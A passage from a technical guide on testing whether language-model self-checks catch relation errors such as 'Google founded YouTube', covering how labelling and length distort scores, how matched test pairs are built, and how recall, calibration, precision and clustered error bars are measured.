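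TRACT measures surface features of the reasoning, such as hedging words, step length and vocabulary shared across sampled responses. It first discards announcements of the answer, so its stability comes partly from its design. It scores 0.45, below chance, on the object-tracking problems with Amazon's Nova Pro. Zollicoffer and colleagues acknowledge that TRACT doesn't check whether a step is logically correct, and that passing both tests doesn't prove that a detector assesses reasoning.

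Their tests don't apply directly to single facts, since a claim like "Google founded YouTube" comes with no chain of reasoning. But a detector checking single facts may similarly react to how a claim or answer is written instead of whether it is true.

### Wrong labels

To compute an AUROC, a tester needs to know which answers are actually wrong. Checking thousands of answers by hand is expensive, so many studies label them automatically by comparing each one with a reference answer. A common tool for this is ROUGE-L, which measures shared words. If L is the length of the longest sequence of words that appears in the same order in both texts, not necessarily side by side, then

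ROUGE-L F1 = 2L / (words in the answer + words in the reference)

Some studies label an answer wrong if this value is below 0.3. The rule can fail in both directions:

| Reference | Answer | Is the answer true? | ROUGE-L F1 | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chad Hurley | YouTube was founded by Chad Hurley with Steve Chen and Jawed Karim in 2005 | yes | 0.25 | wrong |
| Chad Hurley | Chad Smith | no | 0.50 | correct |
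| Google acquired YouTube | Google founded YouTube | no | 0.67 | correct |
| Google acquired YouTube | YouTube acquired Google | no | 0.33 | correct |

The last two rows show how a test can label relation errors as true claims, so that it scores a detector as correct for missing them and counts a false alarm for flagging them. Word overlap would also accept "Google acquired Instagram" if the reference were a full sentence. But question sets often ask only for a name, and "Instagram" shares no words with "YouTube", so word overlap is more likely to catch wrong names than wrong relations.

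*The Illusion of Progress* (2025) measured how much labels of this kind change the results. It scored the same detectors on answers from Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, first with ROUGE-L labels and then with labels from GPT-4o-mini, which judged whether each answer meant the same as the reference. These are the AUROC values for Mistral on questions that people had typed into Google:

| Detector | ROUGE-L labels | GPT-4o-mini labels |
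|---|---|---|
| eRank (from internal activations) | 0.925 | 0.678 |
| Eigenscore (from internal activations) | 0.873 | 0.669 |
| Perplexity | 0.852 | 0.584 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.836 | 0.729 |
| Length-normalised entropy | 0.718 | 0.645 |

With the new labels, perplexity went from apparently good to not much better than guessing, and semantic entropy moved from fourth place to first. The paper reports perplexity's drop as 45.9% because it divides by the lower value, but the drop is 31% of the original value. The effect was smaller with Llama, and some detectors did better with the new labels.

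The researchers also had three people check 200 of Mistral's answers. Only 40% of the answers that ROUGE-L labelled wrong were actually wrong, compared with 74% of those that GPT-4o-mini labelled wrong. The researchers deliberately included many answers on which the two methods disagreed, so both would probably do better on a random sample.

#### When label errors favour one detector

Santilli, Goliński and colleagues (2025) explain in *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models* why bad labels can raise a detector's score as well as lower it. Random label errors that are unrelated to the detector's scores add noise and tend to move AUROC towards 0.5, but they don't favour any one detector. If the same feature affects both the labels and the detector's scores, the result is biased.

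Suppose there are 50 short answers and 50 long ones, with half of each group correct. A detector that flags long answers has a true AUROC of 0.5, because length is unrelated to correctness. Now suppose the labelling method labels every short answer accurately but marks every long answer wrong. Of the 75 answers labelled wrong, 50 are long, while all 25 answers labelled correct are short. The detector's measured AUROC is therefore 2/3 + 1/2 × 1/3, or 0.83. If the same number of labelling mistakes had been split equally between short and long answers, its measured AUROC would have stayed at 0.5.

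This can happen in practice because ROUGE-L F1 favours short answers, and so does the plain probability of a sequence, which falls with every extra token. Santilli and colleagues compared seven ways of labelling answers across four models and four datasets, and found that the ranking of detectors changed with the labelling method. In a check of 450 answers, labels from language models agreed best with human annotators and depended least on length.

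Many newer studies use a language model to label answers. *DRIFT* (2026), for example, rejects word matching as unreliable and uses GPT-4o instead. But a model's labels can also share errors with a detector. Santilli and colleagues warn that using the same model to label answers and detect errors could inflate the detector's score. If a model wrongly treats the claim that Google founded YouTube as true, it will accept the claim as a detector and also label it correct, so the test won't record an error.

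### The effect of answer length

Length can also predict errors when the labels are correct. If each claim in an answer has a 5% chance of being false, independently of the others, an answer with two claims has a 10% chance of containing an error and one with 20 claims has a 64% chance. A detector that only measures length would do well at finding answers with errors, but it couldn't tell which claims in an answer were false.

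*HalluCXR* (2026) found a strong effect of this kind in models that describe chest X-rays. Length alone predicted with an AUROC of 0.78 whether a response contained a hallucination. Among the longest fifth of responses, 97% contained one. The rate didn't rise steadily with length, since it was 59% in the shortest fifth and 35% in the next.

The evidence from ordinary question answering is less consistent. *The Illusion of Progress* used GPT-4o-mini's labels to test the average length of several sampled answers as a detector. The AUROC was 0.72 for Llama and 0.71 for Mistral, close to semantic entropy's 0.77 and 0.73. But in experiments by Santilli and colleagues, length measures ranked last when a language model supplied the labels. One possible reason for the difference is that *The Illusion of Progress* counted refusals as hallucinations, and a refusal is often longer than a two-word correct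 answer.

Studies also disagree about how much existing detectors depend on length. For Mistral, Eigenscore and eRank scores correlated with answer length at 0.89 and 0.80, which may explain part of their drop when the labels changed. Agnimo and colleagues looked for a similar pattern in their only dataset with widely varying response lengths. For one model, the share of hallucinated responses rose from 27% in the shortest fifth to 85% in the longest, but the uncertainty scores did not consistently depend on length.

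A tester can check for this effect by computing AUROC separately for answers of similar length. *Actionable Hallucination Detection* (2026) did this for its own detector and a separate judge. It split the outputs by length into four groups of equal size, in which the share of hallucinations ranged from 45% to 70%. The detector's AUROC stayed between 0.96 and 0.98 across the groups, so differences in length between them can't explain its high score. Among the longest tenth of the outputs, the detector scored 0.87 and the judge 0.80, but 31 outputs were too few to show whether the detector was still better.

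## How should test cases for one type of error be built?

To find out whether a self-check catches claims like "Google founded YouTube", a tester needs a few hundred of them, each with a true counterpart that differs only in the relation. Existing collections contain too few. In *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate across Languages?*, people marked 5,777 errors in five languages, but only 145 were relation errors, including 10 in Arabic. Most testers will therefore have to make their own, which they can do by editing true claims.

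### A procedure for relation errors

1. Write down the definition: both entities are real, a reference database links them, and the stated relation is false. Plan a separate score for role swaps, because some studies class them as entity errors.
2. Collect true triples, such as (Google, acquired, YouTube), from a database like Wikidata. Include obscure pairs as well as famous ones, and confirm each triple in a second source.
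3. Change the relation. Replace "acquired" with another verb that can join two companies, which gives "Google founded YouTube".
4. Swap the roles, which gives "YouTube acquired Google". This step works only for relations that hold in one direction.
5. Make an entity error from the same triple, such as "Google acquired Instagram", so that the test can compare the two types. The name should be closely linked to the subject. Random substitutes, like those Mahaut and colleagues used with T-REx, are often too easy to reject.
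6. Check each false claim against a source that rules it out.
7. Ask people who don't know how the tester made the claim whether it is false and which part is wrong.

The third step is the easiest to get wrong, because an edit can change more than the relation.

| Edit of "Google acquired YouTube" | What goes wrong | What a detector could react to |
|---|---|---|
| Google begat YouTube | the verb is rare | an unusual word |
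| Google founding YouTube | the sentence is ungrammatical | bad grammar |
| Google was one of the original founders of YouTube | nine words replace three | length |
| Google married YouTube | companies can't marry | an impossible event |
| Google competed with YouTube | the claim is true, because Google ran a rival video site before the takeover | nothing, since there is no error |

The last edit distorts scores the most, because a detector loses a point for correctly accepting the claim and gains one if it simply flags every unfamiliar statement. Grammar causes a different problem in languages where changing a verb affects the rest of the sentence. Halluverse-M3 lost many of its Turkish and Hindi relation errors this way, so rewriting the whole sentence is safer in such languages than replacing one word.

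Even if the edits that make claims false are grammatical, they can leave a pattern that a detector can use to spot them. If every true claim contains "acquired" and every false one contains "founded", a detector can get a perfect score by flagging "founded". The tester can prevent this by adding pairs in which the claim with "founded" is true. For example, the Australian airline Qantas founded the budget airline Jetstar rather than acquiring it.

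| Names | "acquired" | "founded" |
|---|---|---|
| Google, YouTube | true | false |
| Qantas, Jetstar | false | true |

Each verb now appears in one true claim and one false claim, and so does each pair of names. A detector that reacts only to the verb, or only to the names, has an AUROC of 0.5 on these four claims.

Role swaps need a similar balance, because the buyer is usually the larger company. The set should include some takeovers in which the smaller company bought the larger one, such as Capital Cities' purchase of the much larger American broadcaster ABC in the 1980s. Otherwise a detector can do well by flagging every statement that a small company bought a bigger one.

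#### Confirming that a false claim is false

A missing database entry doesn't prove that a claim is false. Wikidata could correctly list Google as YouTube's owner and still leave out a contract or lawsuit between them. A company history that names YouTube's three founders is enough to reject "Google founded YouTube", because such lists are normally complete. "Google sued YouTube" is much harder to reject, because sources don't list lawsuits that never happened. Test cases are better built from relations for which a source can show whether a claim is true or false.

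People then need to check the edited text, because the record of an edit shows only what the editor meant to do. In *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate across Languages?*, GPT-4 wrote answers, inserted errors into them and marked the wrong words. Human annotators then marked the same texts, using a Wikipedia article as a reference. In German, the best detector's F1 was 89.5 against GPT-4's marks but 65.0 against the human marks. The best F1 was also lower against the human marks in the other four languages. Part of the gap may reflect the detector's training, which also used errors inserted by GPT-4. The annotators thought 46.5% of the errors they marked were unlikely to fool a reader, so many were probably too obvious for a demanding test.

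Larger projects automate some of this checking. *From Twisted Facts to Rogue Agents* (Qiu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark of about 42,000 pairs in English and Chinese. The researchers used models from several families to insert errors, which keeps the test from reflecting one model's tendencies, and asked for three grades of error, from obvious to subtle. Other models scored each edit, and the researchers kept only the edits that several models scored highly. They also checked fluency and had people inspect the results.

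Grades would also be useful for relation errors. "YouTube acquired Google" is an obvious error, while "Compaq acquired Hewlett-Packard" is a subtle one. But filtering edits with models could remove the errors that a self-check is most likely to miss. If a model uses its own knowledge to judge an edit, it may classify a false claim as true and reject it as a test case.

### Inserted errors and the model's own errors

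Instead of inserting errors, researchers can collect the ones a model makes by itself. These are realistic, but finding them takes a lot of work. For *HalluPeer* (2026), a benchmark on reviews of scientific papers, two experts compared 1,161 real reviews with the papers and found 20 hallucinations, or 1.7%. Relation errors could be even rarer. Suppose 10% of a model's claims are false and 4.7% of the false ones are relation errors, the share Mishra and colleagues found for an early ChatGPT. People would then have to check more than 42,000 claims to collect 200 relation errors.

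Inserted errors are easy to make and come with labels, but the model didn't generate them. This matters most when testing detectors that use token likelihood. Suppose a detector flags every word with a probability below 0.05. If a model gives "founded" a probability of 0.01 after "Google" and a tester inserts the word, the detector will catch it. When a model generates "founded" itself, it has usually given the word a much higher probability, perhaps 0.40, so the same detector misses the error.

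Inserted errors may also be too easy to detect with the other signals. A tester can insert an error into any fact, including one the model knows very well. A model's own errors occur mostly in subjects where its knowledge is poor or wrong, and it is also less able to check itself in those subjects.

#### The same detectors on both kinds of error

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *DetailVerifyBench*, compared how well models detect real and inserted errors in image captions. Gemini 3 Pro wrote a long caption for each of 1,000 images. Annotators corrected the captions, which showed where the real errors were. Gemini 3 Flash then inserted new errors into the corrected captions. The researchers gave the original captions and the ones with inserted errors to the same detectors, models that could see the image and had to mark the wrong words.

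| Detector | Recall, real errors | Recall, inserted errors | F1, real errors | F1, inserted errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.12 | 0.66 | 0.12 | 0.66 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 0.16 | 0.70 | 0.13 | 0.61 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.09 | 0.61 | 0.07 | 0.45 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.09 |

For three of these four detectors, recall was more than four times as high on inserted errors as on real ones. The scoring may exaggerate this gap a little, because about 37% of the original captions contained no errors and could have been counted as zero recall. But excluding those captions would raise Gemini 3.1 Pro's recall on real errors only to about 0.19. A different mix of error types doesn't explain the gap either, since GPT-5.4's recall on wrong numbers alone was 0.13 for real errors and 0.63 for inserted ones.

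The gap probably arose because Gemini 3 Pro made its mistakes where the image was hard to read, and other models had trouble in the same places. An inserted error can be anywhere, including in the description of something large and clear. The gap appeared even though Wang and colleagues had tried to make the inserted errors hard to detect.

Inserted errors were more useful for comparing detectors. Most models ranked in a similar order on both versions, but Claude Opus 4.6 tied with GPT-5.4 on real errors and fell far behind it on inserted ones. A self-check doesn't involve an image, so the gap for factual claims could be larger or smaller than in this study.

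#### How much depends on the way errors are inserted

Some inserted errors are easy to detect because the method used to create them is crude. *The Semantic Illusion* (2025) tested detectors that turn an answer and its source documents into lists of numbers and measure how similar they are. When the researchers created false answers by swapping answers between questions, a detector set to catch 95% of them flagged no true answers. On HaluEval, a dataset of false answers from ChatGPT, a detector set to catch 95% of the false answers also flagged every true one.

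The paper presents this as a contrast between synthetic and real hallucinations. But Belikova and Rykov classify HaluEval as synthetic, because its creators had a model generate false answers and then filtered them. So the result is better evidence of a difference between carelessly and carefully inserted errors.

Carefully inserted errors can even be harder to detect than the errors models make. In *BUMP* (2022), people edited summaries to introduce errors, and automatic metrics were worse at detecting these than errors made by summarisation models. Those models were much weaker than current ones, so their mistakes may have been easier to spot. The study also tested summaries checked against a source document, not claims checked from memory.

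When a model inserts an error into a longer passage, it may also change the passage's style. *Controlled Automatic Task-Specific Synthetic Data Generation for Hallucination Detection* (2024) reports such differences between true and false texts, and warns that a detector can learn to recognise the style instead of the error. Zhang, Gangal and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Hallucination Detection through Perturbation-Based Synthetic Data Generation in System Responses*, had a model rewrite each response twice, once faithfully and once with an error. Because both versions are rewritten, signs of rewriting alone don't show which is false. Short claims like "Google founded YouTube" don't need this step, because the tester can write both versions from one template.

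#### Building a test with both

A test needs inserted errors to show which types a detector can catch, because only an edit can hold everything else constant, and the model's own errors to show whether the detector would help in practice. *OptArgus* (2026), which tests error detection in mathematical models written by AI, has one set with inserted errors and another in which experts label the mistakes several AI models make when attempting the problems. Both sets start from the same 484 verified problems, so a difference in score between them can't come from a difference in subject.

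A tester could do the same for relation errors by asking the model to write short histories of the companies in the inserted set. People would then pick out the claims about how two companies are related, check them, and label the false ones using the definition from the first step. Choosing obscure companies would produce more errors. Belikova and Rykov call errors provoked this way "semi-natural", and warn that such data contains too many of the failures that the chosen conditions encourage. The tester can still use these errors to measure recall, but their frequency is a poor estimate of the base rate in ordinary use.

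### Controls that use no knowledge of the fact

Before testing a self-check, it helps to measure how well false claims can be detected without any knowledge of the companies. One simple control scores claims by length, and another by how rare the verb is. In a third, a model scores the claims with the names replaced, as in "Company A founded Company B". If any control has an AUROC well above 0.5, the wording reveals which claims are false, and the tester has to rebalance the set. Role swaps always pass the third control because both versions become "Company A acquired Company B".

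Wang and colleagues built a control like this into their method. GPT-5.2 read each altered caption without seeing the image and tried to find the inserted errors. The researchers removed the errors it found, told the model that had inserted them how GPT-5.2 found them, and repeated the process once. The remaining errors should be ones that a model can't find from the text alone. With factual claims, a tester can't withhold a language model's knowledge of Google the way the researchers withheld the image, so hiding the names is the closest equivalent.

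#### When 50% is the wrong benchmark

Guessing scores 50% on a test of whether a model gives a true claim a higher probability than a false one, but 50% is a misleading benchmark when the true claim has many possible false versions. Suppose half of the training sentences about Google and YouTube contain "acquired", and the other half are spread evenly over ten false verbs. A model that only copies these frequencies gives "acquired" a probability of 0.50 and each false verb 0.05. It scores 100% on these comparisons, even though it gives the ten false verbs combined the same probability as "acquired".

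*Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training* corrects for this by adding up all the false versions:

share = P(true claim) / (P(true claim) + sum of P for every false version)

In the example, the share is 0.50 / (0.50 + 10 × 0.05), or 0.5. A model that copies frequencies gets 0.5 when half of the text is true, however many false versions there are.

The paper shows how large the effect can be. Half of the mathematics solutions in the training text were correct. When the other half followed one false rule, the paper's small models preferred the correct solution in 47% of pairs. When the incorrect solutions followed either of two false rules, the models preferred the correct one in 79% of pairs. The share barely changed, from 47.9% to 47.8%, even though the rise to 79% looks like a strong preference for the truth.

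The same paper also tested entity substitution in ordinary text. It trained models on Wikipedia paragraphs, half of which had every name replaced by a random name of the same type. On new paragraphs, the models preferred the original to the altered version in 69.5% to 71.5% of pairs. The right benchmark for this result is close to 100%, rather than the 50% expected from guessing. A typical paragraph contained eight names, and each could change into many others, so any particular false version was extremely rare. A model that only matched frequencies would have preferred the original in nearly every pair. The paper draws no conclusion from the result.

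Other models learned from paragraphs in which each replaced term always had the same substitute, such as "Japan" for every "France". Each original had only one false version, so 50% was the right benchmark. These models preferred the original in 45.9% to 48.7% of pairs, so they showed no sign of preferring true text.

The share is hard to use for names. Paragraphs with only one name to replace had about 2,800 possible versions, and even a model trained entirely on true text gave the correct version only 5.6% of the total probability. The share should work better for relations, because a tester can list perhaps ten or twenty verbs that could join two companies. The tester has to count synonyms such as "bought" together with "acquired", and remove any other true verb from the list of false ones.

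A tester can also include relation errors that are more common than the truth, such as the claim that Edison invented the light bulb. A method that only follows frequency should accept that claim, so a detector that rejects it and others like it must be using something besides frequency.

### Facts the model knows and facts it doesn't

If a detector accepts "Google founded YouTube", the model may not have learned how the companies are related, or it may have learned this but the detector doesn't use it. In the first case, questioning the model differently is unlikely to help. To tell the two cases apart, the tester has to check whether the model has learned the relationship, without using the detector.

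A single question isn't enough. Dong, Xu and colleagues give the example of a model that correctly called William Shakespeare a playwright, but answered "boatman" when the question used his nickname, the Swan of Avon. In *Statistical Knowledge Assessment for Large Language Models* (2023), they propose a measure called KaRR, short for Knowledge Assessment Risk Ratio, which combines many phrasings of the same fact. For each fact, it measures how much more likely the right object becomes when the prompt includes the relation, and how much more likely it becomes when the prompt includes the subject:

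relation ratio = P(object, given subject and relation) / P(object, given subject)

subject ratio = P(object, given subject and relation) / P(object, given relation)

KaRR = √(relation ratio × subject ratio)

The probability given only the subject is an average over different relations, and the probability given only the relation is an average over different subjects. Each probability also covers alternative names and wordings. With invented numbers, the calculation for (Google, acquired, YouTube) might look like this:

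| | Model that knows about the takeover | Model that only associates the names |
|---|---|---|
| P(YouTube), given Google and "acquired" | 0.20 | 0.06 |
| P(YouTube), given Google | 0.01 | 0.05 |
| P(YouTube), given "acquired" | 0.0005 | 0.0005 |
| Relation ratio | 20 | 1.2 |
| Subject ratio | 400 | 120 |
| KaRR | 89 | 12 |

Dong and colleagues count a fact as known if KaRR is above 22, so only the model on the left counts as knowing the fact. The model on the right tends to mention YouTube after mentioning Google, whatever the verb.

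But a high subject ratio can make KaRR high even when the relation ratio is low. If the probability of "YouTube" given only "acquired" were 0.00005, the subject ratio for the model on the right would be 1,200 and KaRR would be 38. The model would pass, even though adding "acquired" makes "YouTube" only 1.2 times as likely. A test for relation errors should therefore set a separate threshold for the relation ratio.

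To validate KaRR, Dong and colleagues had people write prompts about 410 facts and rate the answers from GPT2-XL, a model from 2019. KaRR's scores had a rank correlation of 0.43 with these ratings, compared with 0.17 for checking whether the model's top answer to one prompt was right. KaRR also identified 95% of the facts that, according to the human ratings, the model didn't consistently know.

They then tried false facts whose object was a common answer to that kind of question. KaRR counted 1.9% of these as known, while a method that checks whether the answer is among the model's ten most likely counted 64%. These results come from an old and weak model. The researchers chose the threshold of 22 to match human judgements of that model, so a tester using another model would need to set a new threshold.

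KaRR also requires token probabilities. Without them, a tester can ask open questions in several wordings, such as "Who founded YouTube?" and "Which company bought YouTube in 2006?", and count the facts as known if nearly all the answers are right. Both questions are necessary because knowing that Google bought YouTube doesn't rule out that Google also founded it. The tester should avoid asking "Did Google found YouTube?" at this stage, because that is the self-check itself, and using it to select known facts would leave only claims that the check already gets right.

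A low score on facts the model knows means that the detector isn't using that knowledge. On facts the model doesn't know, the score should be close to guessing, except where general knowledge makes one version more plausible. A high score on these unknown facts may mean that the wording reveals the answer.

A model can also get a fact wrong despite knowing it, as in the cases that Tong and colleagues attribute to distraction. *Trust Me, I'm Wrong* (2025) gives examples of such wrong answers with high probability and low semantic entropy. The model's own errors therefore also need to be sorted by whether the model knows the fact.

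### Auditing the labels

Even careful labelling leaves mistakes, and these labelling mistakes can account for much of what a detector appears to miss. In *SHAM-Bench*, Huang and Lane (2026) combined six datasets, including HalluEntity and the test set by Mishra and colleagues, in which people had marked the false or unsupported words. They gave one of the detectors they tested, GPT-5-mini, reference text and asked it to mark the errors.

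GPT-5-mini marked at least part of 75% of the errors that people had marked (7,542 of 10,066). It missed the other 2,524. Huang and Lane asked GPT-5.4 to classify these misses, and it attributed 64% to mistakes by the human annotators. Most of the rest were real errors, such as overgeneralisations (14%) and unsupported details (11%).

If GPT-5.4 was right, about 1,600 of the marked errors weren't errors. Removing them raises the detector's recall from 75% to 89%. But nobody checked GPT-5.4's decisions by hand, and Huang and Lane describe the percentages as approximate. GPT-5.4 and GPT-5-mini also come from the same company, and if both miss the same subtle error, GPT-5.4 will label the annotator's correct mark as a mistake.

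Checking only the misses also favours the detector, because each label thrown out can only raise its recall. Some of the 7,542 errors it found may be labelling mistakes too, which it was wrong to mark, and some of its false alarms may be real errors that the annotators overlooked.

An audit of relation errors should therefore sample claims from all four outcomes: claims labelled false that the detector flagged or missed, and claims labelled true that it flagged or accepted. A person with access to the sources should judge each claim without seeing its original label or the detector's verdict, and should also check the type of error. If 20 of 200 claims labelled as relation errors are actually true, a perfect detector would flag only the other 180 and get a measured recall of 90%. Without an audit, the tester would conclude that it misses one relation error in ten.

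## Which measurements show that a self-check works for that error?

Suppose a publisher wants to use P(True) to look for relation errors in company histories written by a language model, and a person will read every flagged claim. The publisher decides in advance to adopt the check if it catches at least 60% of relation errors and flags no more than six claims for each error it catches. A tester has 600 pairs of claims that differ only in the relation, such as "Google acquired YouTube" and "Google founded YouTube". The results in this example are invented, but a real test would need the same calculations.

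### Choosing the threshold

The tester chooses the threshold on 200 pairs and tests it on the other 400, keeping all claims about any one company in the same set. In the 200 pairs, flagging every claim with a P(True) below 0.6 catches 72% of the false claims and flags 10% of the true ones. The tester fixes the threshold at 0.6 and runs the test once. Trying several thresholds on the test pairs and reporting the best would make the check look better than it is, because the best result is partly luck.

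Kang and colleagues note that researchers generally prefer measures that need no threshold, such as AUROC. But anyone who uses a check has to choose a threshold, and a threshold that works on one set of questions can fail on another. Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues (2025) measured this for 19 uncertainty scores in *Reconsidering LLM Uncertainty Estimation Methods in the Wild*. They chose thresholds to reach a target recall on 500 questions, applied them to 1,000 others, and recorded how far the actual recall was from the target. The table gives the average gap over all targets from 0 to 1. The test questions always came from TriviaQA, and each column shows the source of the questions used to choose the threshold.

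| Score | Llama-3-8B: TriviaQA | Llama-3-8B: Natural Questions | Llama-3-8B: mathematics | GPT-4o-mini: TriviaQA | GPT-4o-mini: Natural Questions | GPT-4o-mini: mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P(True) | 0.035 | 0.087 | 0.255 | 0.123 | 0.163 | 0.200 |
| Stated confidence | 0.172 | 0.182 | 0.280 | 0.084 | 0.131 | 0.142 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.035 | 0.065 | 0.073 | 0.060 | 0.029 | 0.045 |
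| Average token likelihood | 0.030 | 0.093 | 0.103 | 0.055 | 0.035 | 0.049 |

With Llama-3-8B, P(True) missed its target by an average of 3.5 percentage points when the threshold and the test questions both came from TriviaQA, but by 25.5 points when the threshold came from mathematics problems. Stated confidence missed by 17 points even when both came from the same source, perhaps because stated numbers are so coarse.

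A different mix of errors can cause the same problem. Suppose 90% of the errors in the threshold data are entity errors and 10% are relation errors. If one threshold catches 85% of the entity errors but only 35% of the relation errors, overall recall is 0.9 × 85% + 0.1 × 35%, or 80%. A tester who wanted 80% would report success, although the check misses 65% of the relation errors. Catching more of them requires a stricter threshold, which also flags more true claims.

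To address this, the publisher can vary the threshold only by features visible in the claim, such as its verb or subject. It can't set one threshold for relation errors and another for entity errors, because nobody knows which type of error a claim contains before finding out that it is false.

### Four measurements on the same pairs

These are the results for the 400 test pairs:

| | True claim flagged | True claim not flagged | Total |
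|---|---|---|---|
| False claim flagged | 30 | 250 | 280 |
| False claim not flagged | 10 | 110 | 120 |
| Total | 40 | 360 | 400 |

Recall on relation errors is 280/400, or 70%. Recall is the only one of the four measurements that shows how many errors would reach the publisher's customers, but a check that flags everything has a recall of 100%. The false positive rate, which is the share of true claims the check wrongly flags, is therefore needed too, and here it is 40/400, or 10%. It should be measured on the matched true claims, since true claims about more famous companies could give a low rate just because the model is more confident about famous names.

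Accuracy within pairs is the share of pairs in which the false claim has a lower P(True) than its true partner. Suppose this holds in 352 of the 400 pairs, or 88%. Both claims name the same companies, so the model must be responding to the relation or the wording. The balanced verbs and other controls from the construction stage make wording an unlikely explanation. A check that flags every claim about an obscure company would score only 50%, even if its recall were high.

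This measurement can also help explain missed errors. In 110 pairs the check flags neither claim, but suppose that in 80 of them the false claim still has the lower P(True). The model has then responded to the false relation, but not strongly enough for the score to cross the threshold. A better threshold or a score that varies less between companies might catch some of these errors. If accuracy within pairs were close to 50%, changing the threshold wouldn't help. But high accuracy within pairs isn't enough by itself, because a claim in a company history doesn't come with a true version to compare it with.

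Calibration shows whether the reader can take P(True) at face value. The tester groups the 800 claims by P(True) and counts how many in each group are true:

| P(True) | Average P(True) | True claims | False claims | Share true in the test | Share true if 5% of claims are false |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.2 | 0.10 | 8 | 142 | 5% | 52% |
| 0.2 to 0.6 | 0.40 | 32 | 138 | 19% | 82% |
| 0.6 to 0.9 | 0.80 | 100 | 80 | 56% | 96% |
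| 0.9 or more | 0.97 | 260 | 40 | 87% | 99% |

In the test, where half of the claims are false, the model is overconfident in every group, and the average gap between P(True) and the share of true claims is 0.15. This would be a fairly ordinary result, since Bouchard and colleagues found that the scores they tested on single claims rarely had a gap below 0.1. The last column reweights the same counts for material in which only 5% of claims are false. There the model is underconfident in every group, and more than half of the claims with a P(True) below 0.2 would be true. The tester should therefore report calibration at the base rate expected in use. The tester should also report it separately for relation errors and their matched true claims, because overconfidence on these can cancel out underconfidence on other claims.

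### Precision in ordinary material

The tester can now calculate precision for any base rate, provided the claims are otherwise similar. If r is recall, f is the false positive rate and b is the base rate,

precision = r × b / (r × b + f × (1 − b))

For a recall of 70% and a false positive rate of 10%, this gives the following results per 1,000 claims:

| Base rate | Errors caught | True claims flagged | Precision | Claims read per error caught |
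|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 7 | 99 | 7% | 15.1 |
| 5% | 35 | 95 | 27% | 3.7 |
| 15% | 105 | 85 | 55% | 1.8 |
| 50% | 350 | 50 | 88% | 1.1 |

The base rate has to match the claims that the publisher will check. In the texts that Bouchard and colleagues tested, their automatic grader marked between 21% and 35% of claims as false, depending on the model and subject. If about 5% of those errors were relation errors, only 1% to 2% of all claims would contain one. The publisher can raise the base rate by checking only claims about how two companies are related. If 5% of those are false in a hand-checked sample, the reader would read about four claims for each error caught, which is within the limit of six.

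### How precise the results are

Another 400 pairs would give a slightly different recall. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, sets out the standard way to estimate this uncertainty. If a check catches a share p of n independent errors, the standard error is

SE = √(p × (1 − p) / n)

and the 95% interval is p ± 1.96 × SE. For a recall of 70%, the interval is 9 points either side with 100 errors and 4.5 points with 400. Halving the width therefore takes four times as many errors.

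The formula assumes that the claims are independent. Five claims about Google are not independent, because a model that knows Google's history well will probably judge all five correctly. Claims from the same response aren't independent either, since one mistake can lead to several others. Bouchard and colleagues extracted about 25 claims per response, so 400 claims might come from only 16 responses.

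A clustered standard error takes this into account. For every two claims in the same group, the calculation multiplies how far each result is from the average, and it adds these products to the variance. If the check tends to catch or miss a group's errors together, most of the products are positive and the standard error grows. When every group has m claims and the correlation between results within a group is ρ, the ordinary standard error grows by a factor of

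√(1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

If the 400 relation errors come from 80 companies, with five each, and ρ is 0.5, the interval for recall widens by a factor of √3, or 1.73, from 4.5 points either side to 7.8. The factor can be larger in practice. On DROP, a test with several questions about each passage, Miller found that the clustered standard error was 3.05 times the ordinary one. A factor that large would make 400 errors about as informative as 43 independent ones.

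Resampling by group is an alternative that also works for AUROC and precision, which have no such simple formula. The tester draws 80 companies at random from the 80, allowing repeats, and includes every claim about each company drawn. The tester then calculates the result, repeats the process a few thousand times, and uses the range that contains the middle 95% of results as the interval. With only ten or twenty companies, both methods tend to give intervals that are too narrow.

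The software package *evalci* does these calculations, and it was written partly because many published results have no interval. Two runs of the same model can differ by more than the reported gap between two models (*evalci*, 2026). This variation particularly affects consistency checks, because they use random samples. P(True) avoids it if the tester reads the probability directly.

The clustered intervals are 62% to 78% for the publisher's recall and 5% to 15% for the false positive rate. Even with 62% recall and a 15% false positive rate, the reader has to read 5.6 claims per error caught. The check therefore meets both conditions on these pairs.

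### What the check has to beat

A simpler method might do just as well. The tester gives each alternative a threshold that flags 10% of true claims, except for one that flags everything, and runs it on the same pairs. Invented results might look like this:

| Method | Recall | False positive rate | Accuracy within pairs (ties count half) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flag everything | 100% | 100% | 50% |
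| Length of the claim | 12% | 10% | 52% |
| How rare the names are | 10% | 10% | 50% |
| Token likelihood | 35% | 10% | 68% |
| P(True) | 70% | 10% | 88% |

Name rarity can't separate the claims in these pairs, because both contain the same names. It could still help predict errors the model makes on its own, since those are more common with obscure companies, so the tester should run the same comparison on those errors.

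A useful check can score worse than a constant answer if the tester chooses the wrong measure. When 5% of claims are false, a method that never flags anything is right 95% of the time. P(True) is right on only 89% of claims in this example, because its false alarms outnumber the errors it catches. Answering 0.95 every time gives a Brier score of 0.0475. A check that scores 0.06 would be worse than this constant, even though it looks much better than always answering 0.5, which scores 0.25.

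Likelihood is the hardest of these alternatives to beat, but its performance varies greatly between models. Bouchard and colleagues measured how well several scores correlated with the accuracy of whole biographies. Average token probability had a correlation of 0.56 for GPT-4o-mini and 0.47 for GPT-4o, but only 0.03 for both Gemini models. Comparing claims with fresh responses gave a correlation of 0.56 for GPT-4o and 0.73 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. This consistency check therefore beat likelihood by 0.09 on GPT-4o and by 0.70 on Gemini 2.5 Flash, so a tester can't reuse the baseline from a paper that used a different model.

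#### Comparing two methods on the same claims

Suppose a consistency check with the same false positive rate catches 260 of the 400 relation errors, 20 fewer than P(True). If the tester treats these as results from separate sets of claims, the difference is 5 points with an interval of 6.5 points either side, so it could easily be chance. But both methods judged the same errors:

| | Consistency check catches it | Consistency check misses it |
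|---|---|---|
| P(True) catches it | 240 | 40 |
| P(True) misses it | 20 | 100 |

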